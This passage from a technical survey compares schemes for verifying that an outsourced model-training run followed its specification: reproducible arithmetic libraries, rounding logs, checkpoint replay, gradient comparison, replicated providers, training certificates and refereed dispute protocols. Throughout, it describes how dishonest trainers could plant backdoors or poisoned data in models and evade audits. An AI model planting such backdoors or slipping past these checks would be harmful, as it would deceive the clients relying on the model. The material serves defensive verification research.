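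The logs are also large. After compression, they took up 18 to 20 megabytes per training step for GPT-2 and 91 to 96 megabytes for ResNet-50. At that rate, the one pass over the GPT-2 data would produce about 40 gigabytes, and the 100 passes for ResNet-50 more than seven terabytes.

The auditor needs almost none of this information. In each step, the auditor had to correct about 21 of GPT-2's 92 million logged values and about 25 of ResNet-50's 456 million, but nobody knows in advance which values will need correcting. Rounding away five more binary digits removed the need for corrections in these tests, although a longer run could still produce a value close to a rounding boundary.

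### What a dishonest trainer could do with the log

A trainer who knows which GPU the auditor will use could work out where the auditor is likely to copy a rounding choice. With 21 such choices in a step, the trainer could pick from $2^{21}$ (about two million) versions of the resulting weights, all of which would pass the audit.

Srivastava and colleagues argue that this gives the trainer little power, because every version still comes from the right data and settings. Changing the type of GPU moved the final weights by a distance of 1.1 on average, while changing the order of the data moved them by 133.2. They reason that a client who would accept a model trained on the data in any random order would probably accept any model the trainer could produce by choosing the roundings.

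This comparison is reassuring but not conclusive. A random order of examples is very unlikely to plant a backdoor, yet Shumailov and colleagues planted one by choosing the batches carefully. A trainer who chose roundings deliberately could likewise do more harm than random differences between GPUs do. Still, roundings would give the trainer far less control over training than batches do, and nobody appears to have planted a backdoor this way. Srivastava and colleagues leave the question open.

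The auditor should also reject any correction where its own value isn't close to a rounding boundary. The published procedure copies the logged direction without checking this, so a trainer could write false directions for millions of values that aren't near a boundary and change each of them slightly.

### Fixing the order of every sum

RepOps, the library that Gensyn built for *Verde*, makes different GPUs do the additions in the same order. Its main task is matrix multiplication. Each entry of the product of matrices $A$ and $B$ is a separate sum:

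$$C_{ij}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}A_{ik}B_{kj}$$

A program can compute this with three nested loops, over $i$, $j$ and $k$. The loops over $i$ and $j$ move from one entry to another, so the GPU can work through them in any order or all at once. Only the loop over $k$ adds numbers. For each entry, RepOps runs that loop in order on a single core, so every GPU rounds the same partial sums.

Large matrices have enough entries to keep a GPU busy even when the terms of each sum are added in sequence. Some layers of ResNet-50 have 802,816 separate sums for one image, while an A100 has 6,912 cores of the relevant kind, according to *RepDL* (Xie, Zhang and Chen, 2025), which describes a similar library from Microsoft Research. For large matrices, RepOps took about 35% longer than the standard software on a T4 GPU and 60% to 70% longer on an RTX 3090. Small matrices leave more of the GPU idle, and RepOps took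 about three times as long as the standard software for matrices with 256 rows and columns.

| Job with RepOps | GPU | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Training Llama-1B | A100 | 67% |
| Training Llama-1B | T4 | 374% |
| Training DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | A100 | 312% |
| Training DistilBERT | T4 | 258% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-8B with LoRA | A100 | 126% |

Gensyn attributes the high figure for Llama-1B on the T4 to that card's smaller and slower memory. DistilBERT did badly partly because it is small and partly because Gensyn had not optimised some of its operations.

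Runs can differ even when the order of addition is fixed. Xie and colleagues note that software libraries give slightly different results for functions such as the logarithm, and that compilers may rearrange a formula. RepDL therefore rounds the exact result of each basic function in a standard way and fixes the sequence of operations in every formula. It supports only 32-bit numbers. Xie and colleagues call the slowdown mild but give no measurements.

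RepOps needs no logs, and the trainer can do all the arithmetic at the model's final precision. Rounding logs require storage and more precise arithmetic, but the trainer can keep using the GPU's ordinary kernels. Gensyn presents lower precision as an advantage of RepOps, but the 2025 version of RepOps handled only 32-bit numbers, and most large language models train with 16 bits or fewer. Gensyn also attributes the 18-megabyte logs to a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, but the experiment used a much smaller model. The larger one would presumably need larger logs.

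Neither method covered training on several GPUs at once, which large jobs require. The GPUs divide each batch and add up their gradients, in an order that usually depends on the number of GPUs and how they communicate.

### A run on 48 GPUs

Gensyn has since extended RepOps to many GPUs. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter language model on 400 billion word fragments, using 48 H100 GPUs for about four weeks. The design lets anyone repeat a training step on a single device, such as an ordinary processor or an Apple laptop, and get exactly the same bits.

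The researchers first put the data into one numbered sequence that doesn't depend on the number of GPUs. With $R$ GPUs, block $m$ of the examples goes to the GPU whose number is the remainder when $m$ is divided by $R$. An auditor with one device can therefore reconstruct every GPU's share.

They also fixed the order in which the GPUs combine gradients. The cluster had six machines with eight GPUs each. Within a machine, the gradients are added from the lowest-numbered GPU to the highest. The machines then combine their totals $g_1$ to $g_6$ in pairs:

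$$\big((g_1+g_2)+(g_3+g_4)\big)+(g_5+g_6)$$

The auditor's device computes the 48 shares one after another and adds them in this order.

Results can also differ between devices for reasons other than addition order. Many chips can compute $a\times b+c$ with either one rounding or two, so RepOps always uses two. Apple GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, and RepOps makes the other chips do the same. Standard random number generators can give different values on different chips, so RepOps computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence.

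This flexibility makes training much slower. The reproducible version, which used 8-bit numbers for much of the work, was 6.8 times slower than standard 16-bit software on one machine and 5.2 times slower on six. With 16-bit numbers, it was 12 times slower on one machine. Hashing the state of the run added about six seconds per step, or 21% of the total time on six machines. The 8-bit model also predicted text somewhat less accurately than a 16-bit version trained on the same data.

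For an ordinary client, a complete second run on identical GPUs would cost much less than a fivefold slowdown. Donaghy and colleagues instead want to let many members of the public each check a few steps on whatever computer they own. Those people still have to trust the proprietary RepOps library.

### Sums that are the same in any order

The slowdown is much smaller with CertiSum, Rhyner and colleagues' system for 4-bit training. At this precision, fixing the order of addition doesn't make AMD and NVIDIA GPUs produce identical results, because their matrix circuits round intermediate results differently. CertiSum makes sure that the sum needs no intermediate rounding, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result.

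In the 4-bit format, called MXFP4, each number is one of a few simple values, such as 0.5, 1.5 or 6, multiplied by a power of two that it shares with 31 neighbours. After conversion to a common unit, the products in a sum are whole numbers $a_kb_k$. If

$$\sum_k |a_kb_k| < 2^{24}$$

then, apart from extremely large or small units, every possible partial sum fits exactly into a 32-bit floating-point number.

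Adding up these absolute values for every sum would take too long, so CertiSum first computes a quick upper bound, such as the sum of the absolute values in one row multiplied by the largest absolute value in the other. If the bound is below $2^{24}$, the GPU's ordinary result is exact. If not, CertiSum tries more precise checks and, when they fail, recomputes the sum with exact arithmetic. In one training run, 99.2% of the matrix results needed no more than 24 bits. But for some operations the quick checks rarely succeed, so CertiSum goes straight to exact arithmetic.

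In 200-step runs with Qwen3-8B, CertiSum gave identical weights on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, and also when a run switched between one, two and four AMD GPUs. Training took 12% to 61% longer than ordinary 4-bit training with large batches, and 15% to 77% longer with small ones. With large batches it was still at least as fast as 16-bit training. At 200 steps on up to four GPUs, this was a much smaller test than Gensyn's. The method also depends on a format that few older GPUs support directly.

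### Simulating the trainer's GPU

Srivastava and Boneh, who helped develop the rounding logs, later worked on Hawkeye, which simulates an NVIDIA Tensor Core on an ordinary processor and requires no change to the trainer's kernels. To build it, Badash and colleagues fed chosen numbers into three generations of GPU to learn how each one orders, rounds and stores its sums, then wrote software that does the same. In tests with matrices of 4,096 rows and columns, the simulation matched the GPUs' results exactly.

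With Hawkeye, the trainer can work at full speed, but the auditor has to redo the calculation on a much slower type of chip. Hawkeye covers only matrix multiplication, so the auditor needs other tools to reproduce the rest of a training step. It is therefore best suited to checking a few disputed operations.

| Method | Number format | Hardware that gave identical results | Extra training time | Largest multi-GPU test |
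|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core's deterministic mode | 8-bit and 4-bit | Same GPUs in the same arrangement | 2% | Not comparable |
| Rounding logs | 64-bit, rounded to 32-bit | Three types of NVIDIA GPU | 20–40%, probably plus the cost of 64-bit arithmetic | None |
| RepOps, 2025 | 32-bit | Different NVIDIA GPUs | 67–374% for Llama-1B | None |
| RepOps in OPEN-1B | Mostly 8-bit and 16-bit | NVIDIA and Apple GPUs, ordinary processors | 420–580% | 48 GPUs |
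| CertiSum | 4-bit | AMD and NVIDIA GPUs | 12–77% | 4 GPUs |
| Hawkeye | 16-bit and 8-bit | NVIDIA GPUs and ordinary processors, for matrix multiplication | None | None |

All these methods except Hawkeye require the client and trainer to agree on the software before training starts. If the trainer used ordinary settings and the auditor has different GPUs, the auditor will usually have to compare checkpoints that don't match exactly.

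## Replaying parts of the run and allowing for small differences

An auditor whose results don't exactly match the trainer's has to decide how large a difference to accept. Too low a limit fails honest trainers whose GPUs round differently, while too high a limit gives a dishonest trainer room to tamper. Since 2021, researchers have tried setting the limit on the weights, the model's behaviour and the gradients. One recent scheme avoids most of the problem by repeating steps on the trainer's own machine.

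### Comparing the weights

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed a log that a trainer can use to show that it did the work of training a model. They intended it for settling who owns a stolen model and for checking work that a model's owner has outsourced to other people's machines.

During training, the trainer saves the weights every $k$ steps. It also records which examples went into each batch, hashes of those examples, and the training settings. It then encrypts the log so that only the auditor can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.

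To check a stretch, the auditor loads the checkpoint $W_t$ and repeats the next $k$ steps with the recorded batches. If this gives weights $W'_{t+k}$, the stretch passes when

$$d(W'_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) \leq \delta$$

where $W_{t+k}$ is the trainer's own next checkpoint and $d$ is a measure of distance. In the formal definition that *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives, a log is valid only if every recorded update stays within the limit, but an auditor normally tests only some of them.

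The right $\delta$ depends on the hardware, the model, the data and the length of the replayed stretch, so someone has to measure it before the audit. As a rule of thumb, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues suggest the average size of a few training updates. That limit is generous, so it is better suited to finding missing work than to finding a small malicious change.

A raw distance is also hard to interpret, because weights move further in a long stretch than in a short one. Choi and colleagues therefore use a version that divides the distance between the two results by the average distance that the weights travelled:

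$$\frac{\lVert W'_{t+k}-W_{t+k}\rVert}{\tfrac12\big(\lVert W'_{t+k}-W_t\rVert+\lVert W_{t+k}-W_t\rVert\big)} < \epsilon$$

If both runs moved the weights by 10 units and ended 0.5 apart, the difference is 5%.

In each pass through the data, the auditor reruns the stretches where the weights changed most. Honest updates tend to be small, whereas someone who invents checkpoints without training usually has to make a large jump somewhere. This reasoning is less convincing for a backdoor, which may not need a large jump. The paper also mentions choosing stretches at random, which fits better with the rule that the trainer commits before the draw.

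Suppose a run makes 200 passes through the data, each of 400 steps, and the trainer saves a checkpoint every 100 steps. The log contains 800 checkpoints, and an auditor who repeats one 100-step stretch per pass redoes a quarter of the training. Even a much lighter audit reveals most of the dataset. If the auditor repeats a random 1% of each pass, the share of examples it sees at least once is $1-0.99^{200}$, or 87%. This exposure matters only if the trainer contributed some of its own data.

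Many runs start from an existing model. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues want the trainer to supply a separate training log for that model and for any earlier model it was built from. The pass rates of honest logs multiply, so a chain of three logs that each pass 99% of the time passes about 97% of the time. A client who fine-tunes an open language model can rarely get such a log from the model's developer, but can at least specify the exact starting file by its hash.

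The scheme aims to make forging a log take at least as much computation as honest training. That is a sensible goal against a lazy trainer, but a malicious one might do twice the work to plant a valuable backdoor. The scheme also failed to meet this goal. Later work, including *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), forged such proofs by exploiting the tolerance the scheme allows for noise in honest training.

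### Testing what the model has just memorised

Repeating a stretch is expensive, so Choi and colleagues looked for a cheap test that an auditor could apply to every stretch. Their scheme, Proof-of-Training-Data, uses the fact that a language model does slightly better on text it has just trained on. For an example $d$ and weights $W$, they define memorisation as

$$\mathcal M(d,W)=\text{average loss on held-out examples}-\text{loss on } d$$

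Suppose held-out text has an average loss of 3.20 at some checkpoint, and a passage from the stretch of training just before that checkpoint has a loss of 3.05. The passage's memorisation is the difference, 0.15. If it was close to zero at the previous checkpoint, the model probably trained on the passage between the two checkpoints.

The researchers trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. On average, the model's memorisation of the data from each 1,000-step stretch peaked at the next checkpoint and then faded. They found the same pattern in Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published the exact order of the training data, and it was clearer in the larger models. The pattern was weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. This is a problem for a client worried about backdoors, because the last stretches need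 the closest attention.

The test can also estimate how much data a trainer skipped. The auditor measures how much memorisation rose during a stretch, both for held-out examples and for examples that the trainer supposedly used. It then finds the value below which the lowest 10% of the held-out examples fall. If the model really trained on the stretch's data, very few of those examples should fall that low, say 1%. If the trainer skipped half of them, the skipped half behaves like held-out data, and the share rises to about

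$$0.5\times 10\% + 0.5\times 1\% = 5.5\%$$

Dividing this by 10% gives 55%, an upper limit on the share the trainer skipped. For the honest stretch, the limit would be 10%. In experiments where the trainer left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a stretch's data, this limit consistently separated altered stretches from honest ones, although the auditor looked at only 1% of the examples. Because the limit is only an upper one, a high value is a reason to repeat the stretch, not proof that the trainer cheated.

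At that sampling rate, the memorisation tests and the random seed check together use 1.3% as much compute as the training. The auditor also needs compute for any stretches of training it repeats.

For a client who fears a backdoor, the memorisation test's main drawback is that it can find missing data but not extra data, because the auditor doesn't know which extra examples to test. Repeating the stretch of training that included the extra data does reveal it. In the GPT-2 experiments, this exposed even a 5% addition of computer code to a stretch of ordinary web text. But the auditor has to pick that stretch and needs hardware that can run it. For clients without such hardware, Choi and colleagues suggest that the trainer could repeat a chosen stretch itself, saving checkpoints often enough that the auditor can check the short pieces between them.

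### Sending the same work to several providers

RTTD ("Replicate Training To Detect") is the 2025 scheme in which several providers do parts of the same job. It doesn't need a measured limit on how much results may differ. The honest providers' results show how much variation to expect, and the client looks for a provider whose results don't fit.

One provider, the primary server, performs the whole run in stretches of $k$ steps, and the client downloads the weights after each stretch. For $m$ of the stretches, the client also sends the same starting weights and instructions to $n-1$ other providers. It then has $n$ models that should be nearly alike and measures the distance between every pair.

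Jia, Wyllie and colleagues compare the behavior of two models, because models with similar weights can behave differently. Their preferred measure, Zest, starts from a few reference images. For each image, the client hides random parts, uses the model to classify the altered images, and fits a linear formula that estimates how much each part contributed to the classification. The coefficients for all the reference images form the model's signature, and the distance between two signatures measures how differently the models behave.

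Suppose five providers take part. A, B and C are honest, while D and E each plant a different backdoor. The ten distances might be as follows (invented figures):

| Pair | Distance |
|---|---|
| A–B, A–C, B–C | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 |
| A–D, B–D, C–D | 4.0, 4.6, 5.1 |
| A–E, B–E, C–E | 7.0, 7.9, 8.3 |
| D–E | 11.0 |

The client doesn't know which providers are honest, but it has to assume a minimum number, here three. Three honest providers form three pairs, so the client sorts the ten distances and finds the three neighbouring values with the smallest variance, which are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. This minimum-variance cluster is its estimate of how much honest models differ.

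An honest provider should be this close to the two other honest ones. A's two smallest distances, 1.0 and 1.1, fit the cluster, while D's, 4.0 and 4.6, lie far outside it. To decide how much of a mismatch is too much, the client uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two collections of numbers by the largest gap between their cumulative distributions:

$$D=\max_x |F_1(x)-F_2(x)|$$

Here $F_1(x)$ is the share of the cluster's distances that are at most $x$, and $F_2(x)$ is the same share for the provider under test. The gap ranges from zero, when the two collections match, to one, when they don't overlap. The client rejects the provider if a gap this large would occur less than 1% of the time by chance.

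With so few providers, the test can't reject anyone. If a group of three numbers and a group of two come from the same source, they can interleave in ten equally likely ways, two of which separate the groups completely. Complete separation therefore has a probability of 20%, which is too high for the test to reject D. With four honest providers, the client compares six distances with three, and the probability is 2 in 84, or 2.4%, which is still too high. With six honest providers, it is 2 in 15,504. In the experiments, the test needed about six honest providers to classify more than 95% of them correctly, whether the group had eight members or 22.

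The main experiments used 16 simulated servers, half of them honest and half planting different backdoors in image classifiers. Over 15 runs with different datasets and settings, the test classified 239 of 240 servers correctly. The paper's abstract describes this as finding 99.6% of the malicious providers, but the test caught all 120 of them. Its one mistake was to reject an honest server early in training. It also didn't flag honest servers as malicious when the model they received already contained a backdoor. However, the 120 malicious servers used only eight attacks, so they are weaker evidence than 120 independent backdoors would be.

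For groups of five, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues replaced the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with a search for outliers. It made no mistakes, though they acknowledge picking its cutoff after seeing their results. The scheme also correctly classified five servers that fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to sort news articles.

Repeating $m$ stretches on $n-1$ extra servers takes $m\cdot k\cdot(n-1)$ additional training steps. In the example with 45 stretches of 2,000 steps, checking five stretches on three servers takes

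$$5\times 2{,}000\times 2=20{,}000$$

extra steps, or 22% of the run, plus the cost of comparing the models. But three servers don't give enough distances to identify a cluster. The paper's remedy is to send the job to each server five times, as if there were 15 of them, which raises the extra cost to 156%. It worked when one of the three was malicious, although copies from one server are not independent. With eight different servers, the extra cost is 78%. In each case, the client has an 11% chance of checking any particular stretch.

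In return, the client needs a less exact specification than for other kinds of replay. The comparison still worked when the simulated servers used different random seeds, but it failed when the client set a learning rate ten times higher, because the honest models then differed too much.

The scheme works only if dishonest providers don't collude and a minimum number of providers are honest. It also gives every provider a copy of the client's data, which a hospital or bank may not be able to allow. For most clients in 2026, though, the biggest limitation is that Zest works only for classifiers. In 2025 Jia, Wyllie and colleagues knew of no suitable distance for models that generate text, so the scheme did not cover ordinary language-model fine-tuning.

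### Comparing gradients on mixed hardware

OVIG, the scheme by Su and colleagues in which a committee repeats randomly chosen parts of the training run, covers such models. The job description, the commitments and the deposit work as described earlier. The remaining question is how the committee decides whether two results are close enough.

A committee member repeats a stretch and ends with slightly different weights from the trainer's. It then runs the same batch of examples through both models and computes the gradient for each. If $g'_j$ and $g^*_j$ are the two gradients' values for weight $j$, the difference is

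$$\Delta_j=|g'_j-g^*_j|$$

Su and colleagues give two reasons for comparing gradients rather than the distance between the weights. Training software often clips or scales the gradient before updating the weights, which can make a deviation look smaller than it was. Gradients also take account of the loss. If the weights differ by a small amount $\delta W$, the gradients differ by approximately $H\,\delta W$, where the matrix $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Two weight changes of the same length can therefore change the gradient by very different amounts if one matters much more to the task.

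The committee sorts the differences and checks 23 percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th, against a limit for each. It does the same for the relative differences, and a stretch passes only if every percentile is within its limit. A single number such as the usual Euclidean distance would lose information, because it is 0.1 both when 10,000 values each differ by 0.001 and when one value differs by 0.1 and the rest match. For a model part with 24.9 million weights, a random sample of 200,000 gives nearly the same percentiles and takes 0.035 seconds to process instead of 7.3.

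A trusted party sets the limits by running the beginning of the job honestly and repeating it on different GPUs. The experiments used nine types of NVIDIA GPU and one from AMD. For each weight, the trusted party records the largest difference between honest results. They then take percentiles of these values and, for actual use, triple them as a safety margin. Differences between honest runs tend to be largest early in training, so limits from the first part of the run are usually loose enough for the rest.

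To measure how often an honest trainer fails, the researchers set limits from the first 100 steps of several jobs and tested the next 3,000. Even without the safety margin, at most 0.433% of honest steps failed. They also reused limits, with the margin, after changing the dataset, the length of the inputs, the trained layers or the GPU. The highest failure rate was 1.1%, when they applied limits from mathematics problems to a set of general instructions.

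These rates apply to each check, so the chance of a false rejection grows with the number of checks in an audit. If stretches of honest training fail independently 1.1% of the time, an audit of 25 stretches has a 24% chance ($1-0.989^{25}$) of rejecting an honest trainer. A client should therefore calibrate the limits on its own job and keep the safety margin. With limits set this way, the experiments on cheating trainers produced no false rejections.

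Those experiments covered four deviations: leaving out a tenth of each batch, using out-of-date gradients, computing at lower precision than agreed, and altering the input data. The check caught every altered stretch in all four kinds of model tested. When the committee checked single steps, the differences were typically hundreds to millions of times the allowed limits.

For a million-step job, the committee's work and the commitments added 14.3% to the total computation. This assumes five members, a checkpoint every 2,000 steps and an audit of 5% of the run. Auditing 1% would add 3.1%, and auditing 10% would add 28.4%. Frequent checkpoints add a lot of computation because the members have to load and verify each one. With a checkpoint after every step, a 5% audit would make the whole job take 16.5 times as much computation as unverified training.

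These figures exclude calibration. The paper's description suggests that calibration covers five stretches of 2,000 steps and repeats them on ten GPUs, which would take about 110,000 steps of computation, or 11% of the million-step job. The client can reuse the limits for similar jobs, but for a single short job, calibration could take more computation than the training itself.

Su and colleagues also compared their check with the earlier ones. In their test, a dishonest trainer who knew each check's rules tried to change 100 chosen predictions of the language model Qwen3-4B. Without any check, 86 attempts succeeded.

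| Check | Predictions changed, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 86 |
| Proof-of-Training-Data | 86 |
| RTTD, with six honest servers | 64 |
| Distance between weights, every step recorded | 0 |
| Distance between weights, every 2,000th step recorded | 100 |
| OVIG, every step recorded | 0 |
| OVIG, every 2,000th step recorded | 0 |

With a ResNet image classifier, limiting the distance between weights failed in 60% of cases even when every step was recorded, while OVIG again had no failures. These results support the use of gradients, although the comparison somewhat favours OVIG. The researchers reproduced only the central test of each older scheme. RTTD's distance measure was meant for classifiers, and Choi and colleagues had already acknowledged that their method couldn't detect inserted backdoors. Zero successes in 100 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of up to 3%.

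The same researchers estimate that verification with the rounding logs of Srivastava, Arora and Boneh would add 4.75 times as much computation as OVIG and about 1,150 times as much storage. The logs let a replay match the original run exactly, which OVIG isn't designed to do.

OVIG covers only deviations that show up in the gradients, and its security analysis excludes attacks that directly target the optimiser state. The committee compares that state when the optimiser has one, but the experiments don't show how well this would work against a deliberate attack. The cost experiments used plain gradient descent, which keeps no running averages. Most language-model fine-tuning uses Adam or a similar optimiser, which keeps two for every weight. Saving these would roughly triple the size of each checkpoint, and a client would need another way to check that nobody had tampered with them.

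The client also has to trust whoever did the calibration and a majority of the committee. Both need to see the training data, because OVIG offers no privacy during an audit.

### Recording every update

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) moves the repeated steps onto the trainer's machine. Liu and Sharma originally wanted to let readers of a research paper check, without repeating the run, which data a model had trained on. The trainer installs an extra program that monitors the training and writes a certificate. The client or any other verifier then checks the certificate on an ordinary processor.

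At each update, the program records a hash of the batch, a hash of the optimiser state, and a short summary of the weights called a sketch. Afterwards, it records the new state in the same way. It then computes a pseudorandom number from these records and uses it to decide whether to test the update. In the experiments, it tested about 1% of updates. To test an update, it restores the old weights and optimiser state, repeats the update with the agreed code, and compares the results. Each record also contains a hash of the previous record and a signature made with a single-use key, so nobody can later remove or replace a record unnoticed.

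The repeated update runs on the same chips, so it should match the original exactly, and the test needs no allowance for different hardware. The test also compares the entire optimiser state, which helps with the part of the problem that OVIG does not cover.

Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow. The sketch is faster because it first multiplies each weight matrix $\theta$ by a fixed random matrix $Q$ with far fewer columns, and then hashes the much smaller product:

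$$r=\theta Q$$

If a row of $\theta$ has 1,000 weights and $Q$ has ten columns, the sketch reduces the row to ten numbers. Liu and Sharma prove that changing any ten or fewer weights in the row will almost certainly change those numbers. The verifier can compute the same sketch for the delivered model and look for it in the certificate. A match links the delivered file to the recorded run.

A client who supplied the data and fixed their order can compare the hash of every batch with its own copy, so the record of the data covers the whole run. What the program tests only occasionally is whether the updates really used the recorded data and the agreed code. If a test exposes any altered update, the chance of catching at least one of $k$ such updates is

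$$1-0.99^k$$

The predicted chance of detection is 95% for 300 altered updates but only 5% for five. The paper proves a weaker worst-case guarantee. In experiments that changed, added or removed training text evenly across a run, detection rates closely matched the predictions. They were nearly 100% for the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. The scheme also detected added data, which Choi and colleagues' memorisation test could not do reliably.

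A trainer that could restart the run freely could keep trying until the random tests happened to miss its tampering. To prevent this, the recording program generates a random one-time number for each run. The verifier allows only one attempt per number and treats an abandoned run as a failure.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. When models with one or two billion parameters were spread over two GPUs, the system made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. This setup favours the system, which can copy data while the GPUs wait for each other. The system did not change the training itself, since a short run with it gave exactly the same losses as one without it.

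The client has to trust a program on a machine that the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma protect the program by obfuscation, which scrambles the code and the keys inside it so that the trainer can't easily read or alter them. They call this an engineering assumption. Their theoretical version instead uses a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly, but they chose obfuscation to make the system fast. The system has not had a full security audit. They asked Kimi K3, an AI model, to forge a certificate, and it had not succeeded after eight hours. That is some evidence against an easy forgery, but a trainer who stands to gain a million euros could spend much longer and hire specialists.

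The certificate also doesn't cover how the starting weights were produced. If the client let the trainer choose them, the client could receive a valid certificate for a model that had a backdoor from the beginning. A client who chose the starting weights, or who can compare them with a trusted copy, doesn't face this risk.

### Choosing between the schemes

| Scheme | What the client has to assume | What it is best at catching | Extra cost |
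|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Learning | Someone has measured how much honest runs differ | Invented checkpoints and skipped training | Stored checkpoints and the repeated share of the run |
| Proof-of-Training-Data | The trainer hands over its data, code and checkpoints | Missing data in any stretch | 1.3% of training, plus any repeated stretches |
| RTTD | About six honest providers and no collusion | Backdoors in classifiers | 78% for five of 45 stretches on eight servers |
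| OVIG | Honest calibration and an honest committee majority | Deviations that change the gradients | 14.3% for a 5% audit, plus calibration |
| Training Witnesses | The trainer can't tamper with the recording program | Changes that affect many updates | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |

The methods in the table also differ in how likely they are to detect tampering. If a trainer tampers with a single stretch of the run, RTTD with eight servers has an 11% chance of checking that stretch, and a 5% OVIG audit has a 5% chance. Training Witnesses has a 1% chance of testing a single altered update. Any of these rates would probably deter a lazy trainer, who has to cheat in far more of the run than someone altering a single part.

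OVIG is probably the best fit for a client who pays one company to fine-tune a language model, if the client can find a committee and let its members see the data. Training Witnesses suits a client who can't arrange a committee and is mainly worried about a trainer taking shortcuts. Its obfuscated program isn't enough on its own against a malicious trainer with a lot to gain. RTTD is a better fit for someone training a small classifier on data that aren't sensitive, since renting eight servers for a few hours may cost less than calibrating OVIG.

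## Settling disagreements between trainers with a referee

An audit that repeats 5% of a run has a 5% chance of catching a trainer who tampered with a single stretch. Catching that trainer reliably requires repeating the whole run. A client could hire two trainers for the same fully specified job, have them use software that gives identical results, and compare the hashes of the two finished models. If the hashes differ, at least one trainer departed from the specification, and the client has to find out which one even though it can't train the model.

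*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) showed how a client can do this for any computation that is feasible to run. The method, refereed delegation, needs a referee who can check one small step of the job.

### Finding the first disagreement

Let $S_t$ be the state of the honest trainer's run after step $t$ (the weights and the optimiser's running averages), and let $S'_t$ be the state that the other trainer claims. Both start from the client's $S_0$, and they end with $S_T \neq S'_T$. Somewhere in between there must be a step for which

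$$S_t = S'_t \qquad\text{but}\qquad S_{t+1} \neq S'_{t+1}$$

The specification allows only one result for that step, so a referee who repeats it from the state both trainers accept will get $S_{t+1}$. The trainer who reported a different result loses.

To find the step where the trainers diverged, the referee asks both for a hash of their state halfway through the run. If the hashes match, the trainers diverged in the second half, and if not, in the first. The referee repeats this on the disputed half until one step remains, which takes 13 rounds for a run of 8,000 steps. A dishonest trainer can lie about its intermediate states, but this only moves the disagreement to a different step, where it still has to defend a false result. The referee may therefore identify the dishonest trainer without learning where the tampering happened.

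Canetti and colleagues built a prototype called Quin, which settles disputes about ordinary Windows programs, and tested it on live cloud servers. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), adds a protocol with a single round of messages for a narrower class of computations.

With a referee, the client gets the right result if at least one trainer is honest, however many it hires. A majority vote works only if more than half are honest, as does the committee that Su and colleagues use, and a vote between two trainers can't settle a disagreement. Suppose each trainer has a 10% chance of being dishonest, independently of the others. A vote among three fails if at least two are dishonest and return the same wrong model, which happens at most 2.8% of the time. Two trainers and a referee fail only if both trainers are dishonest, which happens 1% of the time, and the client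 pays for two runs instead of three. RTTD, which compares how models behave, tolerates small differences between honest runs but needs about six honest providers.

### Auditing a model after delivery

Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) independently discovered the same idea and describe a "verification game" based on it in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*. They designed the game for TrueBit, a system in which strangers pay one another to perform computations. A solver gives an answer, a challenger disputes it, and judges with very little computing power decide between them. In TrueBit the judges are the computers that maintain the Ethereum blockchain.

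Srivastava and colleagues adapt the game for a client who has hired one trainer and doubts the model it delivered. The client brings in an auditor, and the trainer gives the auditor the settings, the randomness and its rounding logs. The auditor repeats the entire training run, hashes its checkpoints at the same intervals as the trainer and builds its own Merkle tree. The trainer passes if the two roots match.

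If the root hashes don't match, the auditor compares the hashes one level down and follows a branch that differs until it reaches the bottom of the tree. With 1,024 checkpoints, ten levels are enough to find two neighbouring checkpoints where the first hash matches and the second doesn't. A judge then examines only the training between those two checkpoints and can penalise either the trainer for tampering or the auditor for a false alarm, so an auditor can't ruin a competitor with an unsupported accusation. The client may appoint several auditors, and one honest auditor is enough to detect any tampering that changes the weights.

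A guilty trainer's easiest defence would be to stop answering, so a trainer who misses a deadline fails the audit. TrueBit applies the same rule to both sides. The deadline must give an honest trainer enough time to recompute what the other side asks for, which may take hours for a large model. The contract should also specify what happens if a trainer's machines break down during a dispute.

Srivastava and colleagues suggest that a referee might be able to repeat one epoch, meaning one pass through the training data. But fine-tuning a language model often takes only a few epochs, and their own GPT-2 experiment took one. In such cases the referee would be redoing much or all of the training, and would need almost as much equipment as the trainer.

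### How Verde narrows a dispute

*Verde* reduces the referee's work to a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication. Eight of the nine people who wrote the 2025 paper worked at Gensyn, which was building a network that would use the protocol. The ninth worked at New York University and at the research group of a16z, an investment firm that backs Gensyn.

The protocol has two phases. In the first, the trainers find the training step where they diverged. Hashing the state after every step would be slow. Gensyn took about 15 seconds to hash the weights and optimiser state of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on an Apple M3 chip. At that rate, hashing 8,000 steps would take about 33 hours. The trainers therefore save and hash only a few checkpoints during training. If they disagree, they repeat the disputed stretch with more closely spaced checkpoints.

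Suppose a bank orders the same 8,000-step training run from trainers A and B, with 20 intervals at each level. A is honest, but from step 5,273 on, B secretly adds some applications for amounts ending in 37 cents.

| Round | Steps each trainer repeats | Checkpoint interval | Last match | First difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 400 steps | 5,200 | 5,600 |
| 2 | 400 | 20 steps | 5,260 | 5,280 |
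| 3 | 20 | 1 step | 5,272 | 5,273 |

Each trainer repeats 420 steps, or about 5% of the job, and sends the referee about 60 hashes of 32 bytes each, roughly 2 kilobytes in total. If the original run took four days, the second round would take almost five hours, and the deadline for answering would have to allow for that.

With $N$ intervals per level, the repeated share of the run is at most

$$\frac1N+\frac1{N^2}+\frac1{N^3}+\cdots=\frac1{N-1}$$

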